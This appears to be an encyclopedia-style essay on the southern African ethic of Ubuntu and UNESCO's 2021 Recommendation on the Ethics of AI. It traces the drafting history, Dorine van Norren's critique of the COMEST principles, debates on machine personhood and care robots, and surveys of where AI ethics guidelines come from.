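# Ubuntu as a value framework for UNESCO's and other global AI ethics instruments

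## What Ubuntu is and how UNESCO wrote its AI Recommendation

Ubuntu is an ethic and worldview from southern Africa, often summed up in the maxim "a person is a person through other persons". Several writers hold that international texts on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), such as UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), rest on a Western picture of the individual and ought to draw on Ubuntu. The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021 and apply it voluntarily. One of these writers is the Dutch scholar and official Dorine van Norren, who asks in *The ethics of artificial intelligence through the lens of Ubuntu* (2020) whether people with different values would design and use AI differently. She wrote the paper while the Recommendation was still a draft,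 and her criticisms are of a 2019 study by UNESCO's advisers, which she took as her starting point.

### The maxim and its readings

The word "Ubuntu" comes from the Nguni languages, a southern African group that includes Zulu and Xhosa, and other African languages have their own versions. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) includes two of the maxim's various translations, Moeketsi Letseka's "a human being is a human being because of other human beings" and the Kenyan theologian John Mbiti's "I am, because we are; and since we are, therefore I am". Van Norren contrasts Mbiti's wording with Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". Descartes became certain that he existed by examining his own mind, whereas Ubuntu begins with other people.

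The maxim's defenders take it to make a stronger claim than the truism that everybody has parents and neighbours, but they disagree about what that claim is.

According to van Norren, the South African philosopher Mogobe Ramose divides the word *ubuntu* into *ubu*, abstract being, and *ntu*, being as a life force. In his reading, the universe continually takes shape as the two meet, and since *ntu* runs through everything, nothing makes sense in isolation, including people. This is a metaphysical claim about what exists, and it comes before any claim about how to behave. Van Norren adds that, on this view, individuals are real but do not exist apart from the community, the ecosystems and the spiritual world around them.

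The community also includes ancestors and generations not yet born. Ancestors stay connected to the land rather than leaving for a heaven as they do in Christianity, so a person who mistreats the land violates Ubuntu. People owe the rest of the web of life the kind of care a parent gives a child.

In another strand of the tradition, people earn full personhood over a lifetime by fulfilling their duties to others, whereas in everyday English every human being is a person from birth. The usual reference for this idea of earned personhood in African thought is the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti. Van Norren similarly writes that one grows into a person by filling one's role in the community and looking after the wellbeing of others, and that education exists above all to help people do so. She counts having a family and children among the core duties.

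If personhood comes by degrees, an infant or someone who fails morally might seem to count for less. UNESCO's Recommendation, however, describes dignity as inherent in every human and equal for all. The two positions are compatible if "person" refers to a moral achievement and "human being" to whoever has dignity, but anyone writing Ubuntu into an international text would have to spell out that distinction.

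The philosopher Thaddeus Metz reads Ubuntu as a theory of right and wrong conduct. On his reading, what matters morally is a kind of relationship that combines identity (roughly, a sense of belonging together) with solidarity (roughly, concern for how others fare). People can accept this without believing in *ntu* or in the presence of ancestors, which makes it far easier to propose to 193 governments. But the ties to land and ancestors, which Ramose derives from the nature of things, then need a separate defence.

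The choice between the readings can decide whether AI systems count as persons. Christopher Wareham, whom van Norren quotes, argues that AI systems could be "both subjects and objects of relationships of identity and solidarity", and that an African account of personhood could therefore include them. Van Norren thinks this leaves out the metaphysics. She writes that a machine does not live through other machines and sympathises with no one. Her own description of Ubuntu still draws on both Ramose and Metz. She takes the account of being from Ramose, and cites an article by Metz and Gaie for her passage on personhood and justice.

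Van Norren finds Ubuntu practised mostly in homes, townships and villages. It favours sharing over accumulating wealth and, in law, restoring harmony. Among official uses she lists the truth and reconciliation process in South Africa after apartheid, a similar process in Rwanda after the genocide, and South Africa's "People First" policies for accountable government. South Africa's 2011 white paper on foreign policy also has a one-page preamble about Ubuntu, but van Norren found that its writers did not apply the idea consistently in the rest of the document.

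### From the 2019 study to the adopted text

UNESCO's work on the Recommendation began with the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), a group of independent experts that advises UNESCO. COMEST had already reported on the ethics of robotics in 2017. In 2019 one of its working groups completed the *Preliminary Study on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (the COMEST study), which proposed twelve principles and identified Africa's particular challenges as a theme that needed separate attention. UNESCO's Executive Board welcomed the study, according to UNESCO's *Estudio preliminar sobre un posible instrumento normativo* (2019). In November 2019 the General Conference, the assembly of member states and UNESCO's highest governing body, told the Director-General to prepare a recommendation and submit a draft in 2021.

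In March 2020 the Director-General appointed the Ad Hoc Expert Group, 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions, to write the Recommendation. The group worked online because of the pandemic. Its briefing paper, UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), proposed three foundational values: human rights, leaving no one behind, and the protection of the environment. The paper listed solidarity only as an "emerging" principle that many existing AI texts lacked.

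After about six weeks' work, the experts produced UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), dated 15 May. It listed six values. Three matched the briefing, and the experts added human dignity, trustworthiness and "living in harmony", which matters most for Ubuntu.

UNESCO then consulted on the draft from June to August. More than 800 people and organisations responded online, over 500 took part in regional meetings, and about 500 more attended workshops, some for ordinary citizens. Together they made more than 50,000 comments. The experts revised the text and finished UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) on 7 September. They cut the six values to four by merging dignity and human rights into one value and making trustworthiness a result of applying the principles. They also replaced "leaving no one behind"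 with diversity and inclusiveness. "Living in harmony" became "living in harmony and peace".

Governments then took charge of the text. Forty-eight member states and two observers sent comments by the end of 2020, and UNESCO's secretariat spent January and February 2021 incorporating them. The revised text went to member states in March with UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation* (2021).

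Negotiators from 102 member states met online from 26 to 30 April 2021 and got through only a small part of the document. The chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, therefore arranged extra consultations between the formal sessions. In more than 40 hours of talks over 12 days, 130 experts from 70 countries worked through over 300 amendments. These consultations had no decision-making power. The full meeting approved the text, mostly paragraph by paragraph, from 21 to 25 June.

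Ubuntu, like any other ethic brought into the Recommendation, would be subordinate to human rights law. Some delegations feared that "ethics" might come to replace that law. According to UNESCO's rapporteur, Linda Geingos of Namibia, members insisted on a clear hierarchy, with human rights law as the most important source and ethical values as guidance for a fast-moving technology. The drafts support this account. In September 2020 the experts wrote that ethics was not to be equated with law or human rights, and their preamble named ethics first among the foundations of a framework for AI. The adopted text omits the first statement, and its preamble lists international and national law first. Iran and Russia tried and failed to remove a reference to the "precedence of human rights" from another paragraph.

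Ubuntu did contribute to UNESCO's Recommendation. When the United Kingdom asked for the source of paragraph 23, on the interconnectedness of human beings, it was told that the source was Ubuntu. Geingos's report for UNESCO cites Letseka, Mbiti and Ramose as authorities. It takes from Ramose the point that individual and community cannot pursue their purposes without recognising how each is bound to the other, but does not mention the life force. Van Norren had written in 2020 that nobody knew how far South Africa had presented Ubuntu in the UNESCO discussions. The rapporteur's note establishes that the idea reached the text, but not who introduced it.

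The General Conference adopted the Recommendation that November. All 193 member states did so by acclamation, according to UNESCO.

### Legal force, contents and use

A UNESCO recommendation is weaker than a treaty, and states do not ratify it. UNESCO explained to the expert group that the General Conference uses recommendations to formulate principles and norms, and invites states to apply them through legislation or other steps that suit their constitutional practice. Governments are also invited to report on what they have done, generally every four years. In the 2021 negotiations, Russia asked for the words "on a voluntary basis" in the clause on application. Several delegations thought this was already understood but accepted the addition. The final provisions rule out any reading that would replace or alter states' existing obligations under international law.

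The Recommendation has two layers of ethical content. A value is a motivating ideal, and a principle spells out what the ideal requires in practice. The four values are:

- respect, protection and promotion of human rights, fundamental freedoms and human dignity
- environment and ecosystem flourishing
- ensuring diversity and inclusiveness
- living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies

Ten principles follow, given here with a main demand of each:

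- Proportionality and do no harm: use AI only as far as a legitimate aim requires, and never for social scoring or mass surveillance.
- Safety and security: prevent unwanted harms and close off weaknesses that attackers could exploit.
- Fairness and non-discrimination: spread the benefits of AI, with a "responsibility of solidarity" on the most technologically advanced countries towards the least advanced.
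- Sustainability: keep assessing the human, social, cultural, economic and environmental effects of AI.
- Right to privacy, and data protection: handle personal data lawfully at every stage, from collection to deletion.
- Human oversight and determination: keep people or existing legal entities responsible, and as a rule do not cede life and death decisions to AI systems.
- Transparency and explainability: tell people when an algorithm informs a decision, and let them obtain the reasons if it affects their rights.
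- Responsibility and accountability: attribute liability to those who build, run or use the system, according to their role, and make systems open to audit.
- Awareness and literacy: teach the public about AI and the value of data.
- Multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance and collaboration: give marginalised groups a meaningful part, and respect Indigenous Peoples' governance of their own data.

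UNESCO acknowledges that these may conflict, and leaves the balance to a case-by-case assessment that must comply with human rights. Eleven policy areas follow the principles, from ethical impact assessment and data policy to culture, labour and health, and here the recommendations to governments become more specific.

Putting all this into practice depends largely on national governments, and UNESCO has two tools to help them. The Ethical Impact Assessment is for examining AI systems, and the Readiness Assessment Methodology is for examining countries. UNESCO described the latter to a UN commission as one of its tools for implementing the Recommendation. UNESCO says both tools are meant to assess how well a country's laws, policies and institutions can cope with AI, and whether AI systems match the Recommendation's values and principles.

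Many governments have taken up the readiness assessment. When UNESCO launched Chile's report, it said it was working with more than fifty countries, including Senegal and Morocco. UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) came out that November. India's assessment was released at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment* (2026). El Salvador has also received one, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*. Implementing the Recommendation is still voluntary, according to OECD's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a policy database entry from May 2026.

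A readiness report is a diagnosis that UNESCO typically prepares with the government concerned. The spread of these reports is good evidence that governments find the Recommendation a usable standard for assessment. It is much weaker evidence that any government has changed a law because of the Recommendation, and even weaker evidence that the value drawing on Ubuntu has changed how anyone builds an AI system.

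## Van Norren's case for reading UNESCO's principles through Ubuntu

Dorine van Norren came to AI from diplomacy and development studies. From 2016 to 2020 she coordinated UNESCO affairs for the Netherlands, on secondment from the Dutch foreign ministry to the education ministry. Her 2017 doctoral thesis examined the UN's Sustainable Development Goals through Ubuntu and two other non-Western philosophies. African governments signed those goals, but in her view an African framework would have looked quite different, and she makes much the same criticism of AI ethics.

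Her argument exists in two versions. She wrote the first, a working paper, for "Africa Knows!", a conference that ran from December 2020 to February 2021. The paper has only her name on it, but the conference's listing, van Norren and Verbeek's *The ethics of AI and Ubuntu*, names the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek as co-author. Verbeek had chaired the drafting of the COMEST study, which the paper reviews. The journal version, van Norren's *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective* (2022), appeared online that December. The Recommendation was a year old by then, but her abstract still describes a critical review of the COMEST study. She calls the article exploratory because little literature on AI and Ubuntu existed.

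Van Norren first points out that the companies and researchers making AI are mainly in the West or China, and that Africans have had little part in designing the algorithms or writing the guidelines. She argues that African traditions understand rights and duties differently, so a text that rests on human rights can look universal and still leave African ethics out. She therefore disagrees with the common answer that human rights already protect everyone. The development economist Dorothy Gordon, for example, told the World Science Forum in 2019 that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights should be the bedrock of any future text. Van Norren also doubts that regional guidelines would be enough, since so much of the technology comes from outside Africa.

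Van Norren describes the problem as epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people as knowers, and applies it to whole systems of knowledge. Discussions of AI bias usually cover only discrimination, as with an Amazon hiring tool that favoured men. Better data might fix that tool's bias, but it would not settle whose idea of a good society the tool should serve.

### The twelve principles

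Van Norren sets each COMEST principle beside an Ubuntu counterpart:

| COMEST principle | What it asks for | Her Ubuntu counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | AI that meets international human rights standards | Human relations, including future and past generations |
| Inclusiveness | Less bias, more diversity, no new digital divide | "I am because we are" |
| Flourishing | AI that improves the quality of life | Wellbeing of the community, and human-ness |
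| Autonomy | Human control at all times | Autonomy of group and individual |
| Explainability | Insight into how AI works | Explainability towards the group |
| Transparency | Openness about training data | Transparency towards the group |
| Awareness and literacy | Citizens who understand algorithms | Education for moral personhood that benefits the group |
| Responsibility | Developers and companies that consider ethics | Duties towards society and AI |
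| Accountability | Ways to attribute AI-driven decisions | Accountability towards society |
| Democracy | AI in line with democratic principles | Participatory democracy and consensus building |
| Good governance | Regular government reports on AI in policing, intelligence and security | Restorative justice and nation building |
| Sustainability | Benefits weighed against the environmental cost of production | Harmony with nature and with future and past generations |

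Van Norren thinks flourishing, responsibility and inclusiveness fit Ubuntu best, because moral personhood in Ubuntu means taking responsibility for the community and attending to the flourishing of the whole. But she finds the COMEST definition unclear about whether flourishing belongs to the individual or to society. She also notes that the responsibility principle applies only to developers and companies and doesn't address who benefits from AI or where the profits go. She considers "inclusiveness" itself a Western term, since in Ubuntu nobody is a person apart from others.

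Van Norren sees human rights, sustainability and good governance as more plainly Western. For governance, she cites the negotiations over the Sustainable Development Goals. China and the G77, a bloc of developing countries, objected to a goal about the rule of law, and negotiators recast it around "peaceful, inclusive societies". This shows that the vocabulary was contested, but it is weak evidence that the objectors wanted restorative justice, since some governments have their own reasons to dislike scrutiny of their courts.

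Van Norren's counterparts change the COMEST principles to different degrees. For explainability, transparency and accountability, she keeps the duty but says it is owed to more people. For autonomy, she adds a demand that the group help decide what AI is for, but gives no rule for when the group and one of its members disagree. For good governance, she replaces the duty with nation-building. Citizens can check whether a government has reported on its use of AI in policing, but a government could claim to be building the nation while publishing nothing. This counterpart would work better as an addition to the COMEST principle than as a substitute for it.

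### Privacy, wealth and collective decisions

In her working paper, van Norren stresses openness to fellow members of the group over individual privacy, even in medicine. In the 2022 article, she adds that Ubuntu calls for stronger protection of group privacy. For example, if a village clinic kept its records on an app, relatives and neighbours might learn of a diagnosis and come to help, but a company could not take the records without the village's agreement.

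That second protection is needed because if half the village shares its health data, an insurer can estimate the risks of the half that refused, and no individual can prevent this by refusing. But the people someone most needs to keep a secret from are often relatives and neighbours. Group privacy does not help a woman who hides an HIV diagnosis from a violent husband, so the position also needs an individual right against the group.

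In economics, van Norren puts sharing above competition. She cites a proverb from Ramose that anyone who must choose between wealth and another's life should choose the life. AI may raise productivity, but she expects it to harm those at the bottom and concentrate power among its owners in a society organised around accumulating wealth. She finds support in Article 27 of the Universal Declaration, which entitles everyone to share in the benefits of science, although she thinks a collective benefit is more than the sum of individual shares. In the article she goes further and speaks of an "anticapitalist logic".

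Segun similarly argues in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence* that relational community and human dignity may conflict directly with the basic motive for corporate adoption of AI. If a firm trained a crop-disease model on photographs from Kenyan farmers, the COMEST responsibility principle would require it to consider ethics as it built the model. Van Norren would also want to know what the farmers get from the sales. This is a gap in the principle, though her working paper leaves open whether a tax, shared ownership or free access should fill it. People could also argue from socialism or ordinary ideas of fairness that the farmers should benefit.

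Van Norren writes that people in the West associate democracy mainly with elected representatives, while Africans give priority to participation and consensus. On her model, a town considering face-recognition cameras would keep talking until the objectors could accept the outcome, where a council might otherwise vote. UNESCO is familiar with consensus, since its members adopted the Recommendation by acclamation. But requiring consensus can give one stubborn party a veto or push dissenters into silence. African philosophers also disagree about its value. On individuality in Ubuntu, van Norren cites an article by M. O. Eze subtitled "Against Consensus as a Regulative Ideal".

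### Language and machines that learn ethics

Van Norren thinks some of this ethic disappears before anyone writes a principle. Part of the meaning of *ubuntu* lies in the word's grammar and disappears in English translation. Programmers then lose metaphors and double meanings when they turn English into the formal languages that computers process. The COMEST study had already warned of both losses. Van Norren adds that speakers of African languages probably lose more than Dutch speakers, because African languages embody a communal philosophy further from English.

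Van Norren's linguistic argument is shaky. She calls English noun-based and result-oriented, and African languages verb-based and process-oriented. But Africa has about two thousand languages, and *ubuntu* is itself a noun, with a prefix that Nguni speakers use to form abstract nouns. The technical half of her argument is also dated, because language models learn from enormous quantities of ordinary text, and the language of that text matters far more than the language of the code. Her worry still makes sense when applied to the training text, since a model trained on little Zulu may well interpret a Zulu proverb through English ideas. She does not test how often that happens in the working paper.

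Van Norren would combine two ways of giving machines an ethic because each has weaknesses. In a top-down approach people write the rules, and in a bottom-up approach the machine learns from examples and from its mistakes. Drawing on a 2018 thesis by Mitchell-Ron Black, she argues that written rules often fail in real situations and that universal rules overlook local differences, while learning from mistakes is difficult to arrange. A care system using both approaches might follow a fixed rule against sending medical records to outsiders, and learn from examples how a young person should speak to an elder. In the article she calls for "intercultural deep learning algorithms".

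Van Norren conflates rules for governments with rules in a machine's software. One of her reasons for doubting rules is that UNESCO's guidelines are non-binding. Governments may ignore them, but that has no bearing on whether a machine can follow the rules in its software. Learning from examples has a danger that she describes elsewhere, which is that machine learning draws on the past and repeats its discrimination. For example, a system that learned about care from existing households would probably learn that daughters do the washing.

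So somebody has to choose the examples, and van Norren doubts that African philosophers or sages would get the chance. At least one African philosopher did help to write the Recommendation. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African professor of philosophy, belonged to the expert group, according to Rathenau Instituut's *Trustworthiness of AI is mainly a socio-technical concept*. Her membership only partly answers the doubt, because van Norren also points out that many African philosophers studied in Westernised institutions.

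### Whether a machine could be a person

Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, and some imagine minds that run on machines. Van Norren sees this as Descartes's thinking self taken to its extreme. In her account of Ubuntu, intelligence also involves intuition, which she locates in the pelvis, and the heart, which mediates between intuition and reason. A copied mind would lack most of this. In 2020 she called Ubuntu "fundamentally opposed" to transhumanist thinking, and in the 2022 abstract she writes that it "largely rejects" transhumanism. The milder wording is easier to defend, because her working paper cites A. K. Fayemi's view that African ideas of personhood contain some transhumanist elements.

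The most developed objection to van Norren's position on machines comes from Wareham (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood*, a reprint of the article she had criticised. Wareham sets aside earned personhood and asks whether AI could have full moral status and the rights that go with it.

Wareham bases his test for personhood on Metz's relationships of identity and solidarity. First, a person must be able to take part in these relationships as a subject, for example by working towards shared ends and feeling glad when others' lives go well. Second, a person must be a possible object of them, so that ordinary humans could include it in their "we", sympathise with it, and harm or benefit it. Wareham argues that a machine could pass, since people already grow attached to robots, and that one that consistently appeared to be a subject should get the benefit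 of the doubt. He does not claim that any existing machine passes.

Wareham gives a moral and a practical reason for trusting appearances. The moral reason is that denying full status to a real person, as slaveholders did, is a far worse mistake than granting it to something that lacks it. The practical reason is that moral feeling would be very hard to fake. He cites Mark Bedau's claim that an unthinking device able to pass for human in conversation would have to store more pieces of information than the universe has particles, and he supposes that faking moral feeling would take at least as much. This reason is weaker now, because Bedau's figure applies to a machine that looks up every reply in a giant table, and today's language models easily produce convincing sympathy without one, though whether they feel anything is disputed.

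Van Norren answers that AI lacks *ntu*. She grants that a machine can be intelligent, have relations with people and change a community, but says a person also has feeling, intuition, a soul and the capacity to grow morally. However, she describes *ntu* as underlying all things, including the land, so she needs to explain why soil has it and a computer does not. Her answer also will not persuade anyone who follows Metz in doing without *ntu*. Her table includes duties "towards society and AI", but she does not explain what people would owe to a machine that is not a person.

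Van Norren reads Ubuntu as excluding machines, but other readers of the tradition can reasonably reject that reading. In *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022) draw on Ubuntu to count a robot as a person. The robot is Klara, a sick girl's companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, and she qualifies because she fills her place in the family admirably and forms close relationships. They deny the same standing to Adam, a robot in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me* who is sentient and rational but has no close ties, although many standard Western theories would grant it to him.

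### A care robot for an older person

Her argument about care is stronger, and much of it doesn't depend on *ntu*. Suppose an eighty-year-old woman with early dementia lives alone, near her teenage grandson. A clinic offers her a robot that can lift her out of bed, remind her to take her pills and talk with her.

The first concern is her dignity and consent. She should understand what the robot does and records, know that it is a machine, and be free to send it back. As her dementia advances, someone must keep checking that she still wants it. She may prefer to be washed by a machine because help from a relative embarrasses her. If these conditions are met, someone who looks only at her rights has little reason to object.

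Van Norren would also consider the grandson. Even if the robot respected all of the grandmother's rights, the family could still lose something. Caring for elders is one way people acquire moral personhood, so the grandson loses a chance to grow when the robot takes over a task. He also loses time with someone who has seen more of life than he has. On Van Norren's account, the two exchange life force as he cares for her, and illness and dementia have a meaning beyond the practical tasks.

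In both versions of her abstract, van Norren allows that AI may help people to receive care from their home and community, so this is not a case for banning care robots. A robot that did the lifting while the grandson sat and talked with his grandmother would fit that aim better than one that kept her company so that he could stay away. Caroline Emmer De Albuquerque Green, in the University of Oxford's *How concerned should we be about carebots* (2025), likewise thinks that carebots may become "care collaborators" but will supply only one component of care. Van Norren fears, however, that technology may gradually displace human aid in a capitalist economy.

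In *Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots*, Friedman (2022) reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to a life force. Friedman argues that people become "fully human", in the moral sense, through relationships of equality, reciprocity and solidarity. A person can care about a present-day robot, but the robot only simulates caring back, so someone who spends time with robots in place of people misses the relationships in which character develops. Friedman limits the argument to current technology, and a robot that really could reciprocate would reopen the question.

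Two objections remain. The first is that the grandmother's care should not depend on what it does for her grandson's character, and if she wants the machine to wash her, that wish ought to prevail. The second is that praising care in general can obscure who does it. In many families wives and daughters do the work, and talk of moral personhood could become one more reason not to relieve them. *Care Robots, Crises of Capitalism, and the Limits of Human Caring* (2021), an article in a journal of feminist bioethics, holds that such robots are not necessarily damaging and warns critics against exclusionary images of the ideal carer. Van Norren can answer the second objection only if grandsons owe the care as much as granddaughters do.

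### How sharp the contrast with Western thought is

The care example also makes her distinction between Western and African thought less clear. Western philosophers of virtue and care have argued that giving care has moral value for the carer. Friedman cites Jennifer Parks, whose objection to replacing human care workers rests on relational autonomy, the view that relationships form and sustain people's capacity to govern their own lives. Communitarians such as Charles Taylor have long argued that people form their identities in dialogue with others. Jecker, Atuire and Ajei point to feminist and disability scholars who ground personhood in relationships. Wareham uses "Western" and "African" only for ideas that are probably more common in one region than in the other, and claims no moral consensus in either.

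Van Norren draws on such allies herself. She quotes the Argentine philosopher Miguel Benasayag, who says that nobody thinks only for themselves, and the theologian D. A. Forster, who connects Ubuntu with the Christian belief that people discover their identity in relationships. She also writes that Ubuntu does not seek to replace Western moral philosophy. Her criticism works best against one influential strand of Western thought, which starts from the separate, rational individual. If that strand is her target, Ubuntu's overlap with other Western traditions helps her case, because a government in Europe or Latin America could accept her points about group privacy or the grandson's visits for its own reasons. Care ethics and communitarianism offer much less support for a duty to ancestors.

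## Whether global AI principles overrepresent Western individualist values

Van Norren's criticism of the COMEST principles is one instance of a wider complaint about AI ethics. The complaint usually combines three claims: that Western bodies wrote most of the guidelines, that the guidelines are individualist in content, and that this wrongs or harms people elsewhere. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, knowing where a guideline was written isn't enough to establish whether its content is individualist or communal.

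### Who wrote the guidelines

The claim about authorship is well supported. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, searched the web and existing collections until April 2019 and kept 84 documents that set out ethical principles for AI. In their preprint, 20 came from the United States, 14 from the United Kingdom, 19 from EU institutions or other EU member states, and four from Japan. No African or South American country had issued one except through an international organisation. Jobin said in Science|Business' *Who should write the rules for AI?* (2019) that the global south "is missing in the landscape".

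Some of that absence comes from the method. The three researchers included only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, so a guideline published only in Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic could not have been counted.

Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, more than doubled the sample and added Spanish and Portuguese to the languages covered. They merged two public inventories, searched for more documents, and ended with 200 from 37 countries. Team members coded each document by hand, and one of them then rechecked the whole set. The United States and Canada accounted for 69 documents and Western Europe for 63, together about two-thirds of the total. Seven came from Latin America and one from Africa.

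The team found only 11 documents from China and about one from India, although both countries do a great deal of AI research. It suspected that these counts were low because of the languages its members knew, a lack of good databases, and their unfamiliarity with where to look. It also noted that African governments often address the same problems in other forms. Seventeen of the African Union's 55 members, for example, had privacy or data protection laws, which a search for "guidelines" misses.

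Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, cites Corrêa and colleagues and writes that none of the recent comprehensive surveys identified an initiative from Africa. This is slightly wrong, because Corrêa and colleagues report one, but one is still very few for a continent with nearly a fifth of the world's people.

Both surveys are now dated, and almost two-thirds of the documents in the larger one are from 2017 to 2019. A more recent count, *Governance Gaps* (2025) by the Brazilian think tank Igarapé Institute, covers 734 AI policy instruments issued between 2011 and 2024. It includes laws, national strategies and government programmes as well as ethical principles, so its figures are not directly comparable with the older ones. Europe and Central Asia account for just over 40% of the instruments, North America for about a fifth, and sub-Saharan Africa for 2% (15 instruments). The share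 from the Global South (roughly, developing countries) rose from 20% in 2017 to 38% in 2024, but only two of the 2024 instruments came from sub-Saharan Africa. The institute warns that its data for recent years may be incomplete.

### What the guidelines contain

The evidence on content is more mixed. Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues coded, 73 mention transparency, 68 justice or fairness, 60 the avoidance of harm, 60 responsibility and 47 privacy. Freedom and autonomy appear in 34, dignity in 13 and solidarity in six. If the guidelines centred on the self-governing individual, autonomy should rank near the top, but it appears in under half of them. The near-absence of solidarity supports the critics more strongly. The counts therefore fit the criticism that the guidelines neglect communal values better than the criticism that they overemphasise individualist ones.

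A count of principles also can't show what the writers meant by them. A researcher coding the documents would record "transparency" whether a bank had to explain its lending algorithm only to the rejected applicant or also to the community it has stopped lending to. Corrêa and colleagues found the same five leading principles in Europe and North America. Four of them also led in Asia, where the principle of doing good and avoiding harm displaced accountability from fifth place. People in these regions may share the same values, or they may use the same words for different ones.

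The philosophical version of the charge doesn't depend on counting. Mhlambi, in *From Rationality to Relationality*, a 2020 paper for Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights, locates the individualism in the idea of a person behind the technology. In outline, the argument is:

1. A dominant Western tradition defines a person by the capacity to reason, which each individual has independently of others.
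2. AI developers set out to reproduce that capacity, so AI inherits this view of what a person is.
3. According to Ubuntu, people become persons through their relationships, and everything in the universe is connected in a similar way.
4. The harms that AI causes, above all through automated decisions, are therefore at bottom violations of relational personhood.

Mhlambi later developed the argument with the philosopher Simona Tiribelli in a 2023 article about AI ethics as well as AI. Yilma cites it for the claim that people design and govern AI on the basis of values prized in the West, such as individual autonomy. Mhlambi and Tiribelli propose rethinking autonomy as relational, so that protecting people's choices includes protecting the relationships that make them able to choose. For example, a teenager might freely agree to use a chatbot and gradually stop seeing friends. On the relational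 view, the teenager may be losing some of the ability to choose well, whereas a thinner view of autonomy would require only the teenager's consent.

The step about inheritance is the hardest to accept. An engineer can build a credit-scoring system without any theory of personhood, and the system will judge each applicant by the records of similar people, not as an isolated reasoner. Mhlambi could answer that resemblance in a database is not a relationship, and that a system based only on such resemblances misses what matters about people. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't depend on where the engineers got their idea of a person.

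Most of the cases also don't require so strong a conclusion. An algorithm that wrongly denies a family its benefits already violates ordinary principles of fairness. Ubuntu makes the most difference where each individual has consented or is no worse off, but something they shared has been damaged.

### One value in three versions

The claim about content can be tested more closely on UNESCO's Recommendation, because its drafts survive and one of its values had an African source. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, the South African philosopher in the expert group, chaired the bureau that oversaw the final drafting. She told the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that studies technology and society, that the experts had combined ideas from Africa, Latin America and Asia in a new value first called "living in harmony". The idea that people are interconnected came from Ubuntu, which she explained by saying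 that if she denies another person's dignity, she denies her own. The idea of harmonious coexistence with nature came from Latin America and Asia. She has since named Buddhism and Taoism among the sources.

UNESCO's Recommendation never mentions Ubuntu by name, so a reader has to recognise it from the wording. That wording changed a good deal between the draft of May 2020, the draft sent to governments that September, and the text that UNESCO's members adopted in November 2021.

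| | May 2020 | September 2020 | November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the value | Living in harmony | Living in harmony and peace | Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies |
| The "greater whole" to which every human belongs | "diminished when others are diminished in any way" | The same | "thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive" |
| The bond between people | Interconnectedness | Adds an "uncalculated bond of solidarity", "tending towards consensus with others" | Keeps the bond, now "tending towards care for others" |
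| What AI must not undermine | The safety of human beings | The same | Adds freedom, autonomous decision-making and the safety of communities |
| Reason given for the prohibitions | Harm to "humankind as a collective" | The same | Omitted |
| Human rights | Not mentioned under this value | Not mentioned under this value | The value must be consistent with them |

The May wording closely resembles a well-known account of Ubuntu by Desmond Tutu, the archbishop who chaired South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission. In *No Future Without Forgiveness* (1999), Tutu writes that a person with ubuntu knows that he or she "belongs in a greater whole" and is "diminished when others ...". The likeness suggests that the experts probably had this passage in mind, directly or at second hand, but nobody involved appears to have confirmed it. UNESCO's draft differs in saying that the whole is diminished,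 rather than the person. Ruttkamp-Bloem's explanation, that she loses her own dignity by denying someone else's, is closer to Tutu than the draft was.

With the change from "diminished" to "thrives", the sentence no longer expresses what is distinctive about Ubuntu, though it doesn't contradict it. Under the May wording, any loss to anyone is a loss to the whole. If a faulty algorithm cuts off one family's benefits, the neighbours have lost something too, even if they never hear about it. Under the adopted wording, the whole thrives if everybody is able to thrive. A strict individualist can agree with that, because on the individualist view a society is just the people in it and does well when they do.

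The other changes are harder to read as a retreat into individualism. The negotiated text kept the phrase "organic, immediate, uncalculated bond of solidarity", which is a remarkable thing for 193 governments to endorse. "Care for others" arguably expresses Ubuntu better than "consensus", whose place in Ubuntu African philosophers dispute. Consensus no longer appears in this value, but the governments added "consensus building" to the Recommendation's list of objectives.

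Changes elsewhere in the text also weakened the collective language in some places and strengthened it in others. The September draft protected privacy "both at the personal and collective level", but the adopted paragraph on privacy omits the phrase, which is a loss for anyone who shares van Norren's concern for group privacy. The "obligation of solidarity" on technologically advanced countries became a "responsibility". The September draft protected human beings from harm, while the adopted text protects every "human being or human community" and adds cultural harm to the list. Governments also added respect for Indigenous Peoples' governance of their own data.

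There is no known record of why governments dropped "harmony", "consensus" and "diminished". They inserted human rights at the same point, which fits the insistence throughout the 2021 negotiations that ethics must not displace human rights law. Ruttkamp-Bloem calls the result a solid compromise but regrets that it lost a fair amount of its cultural content. She has also objected to the assumption that a value not expressed in Western terms must conflict with international law, which suggests that she had encountered that assumption. But a government could dislike the word "harmony" without objecting to Ubuntu. China's leaders had made "harmonious society" an official slogan in the 2000s, and Chinese internet users began to describe censored posts as "harmonised". Some delegations may have had this in mind, but that is a guess.

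### Epistemic injustice and ethical colonialism

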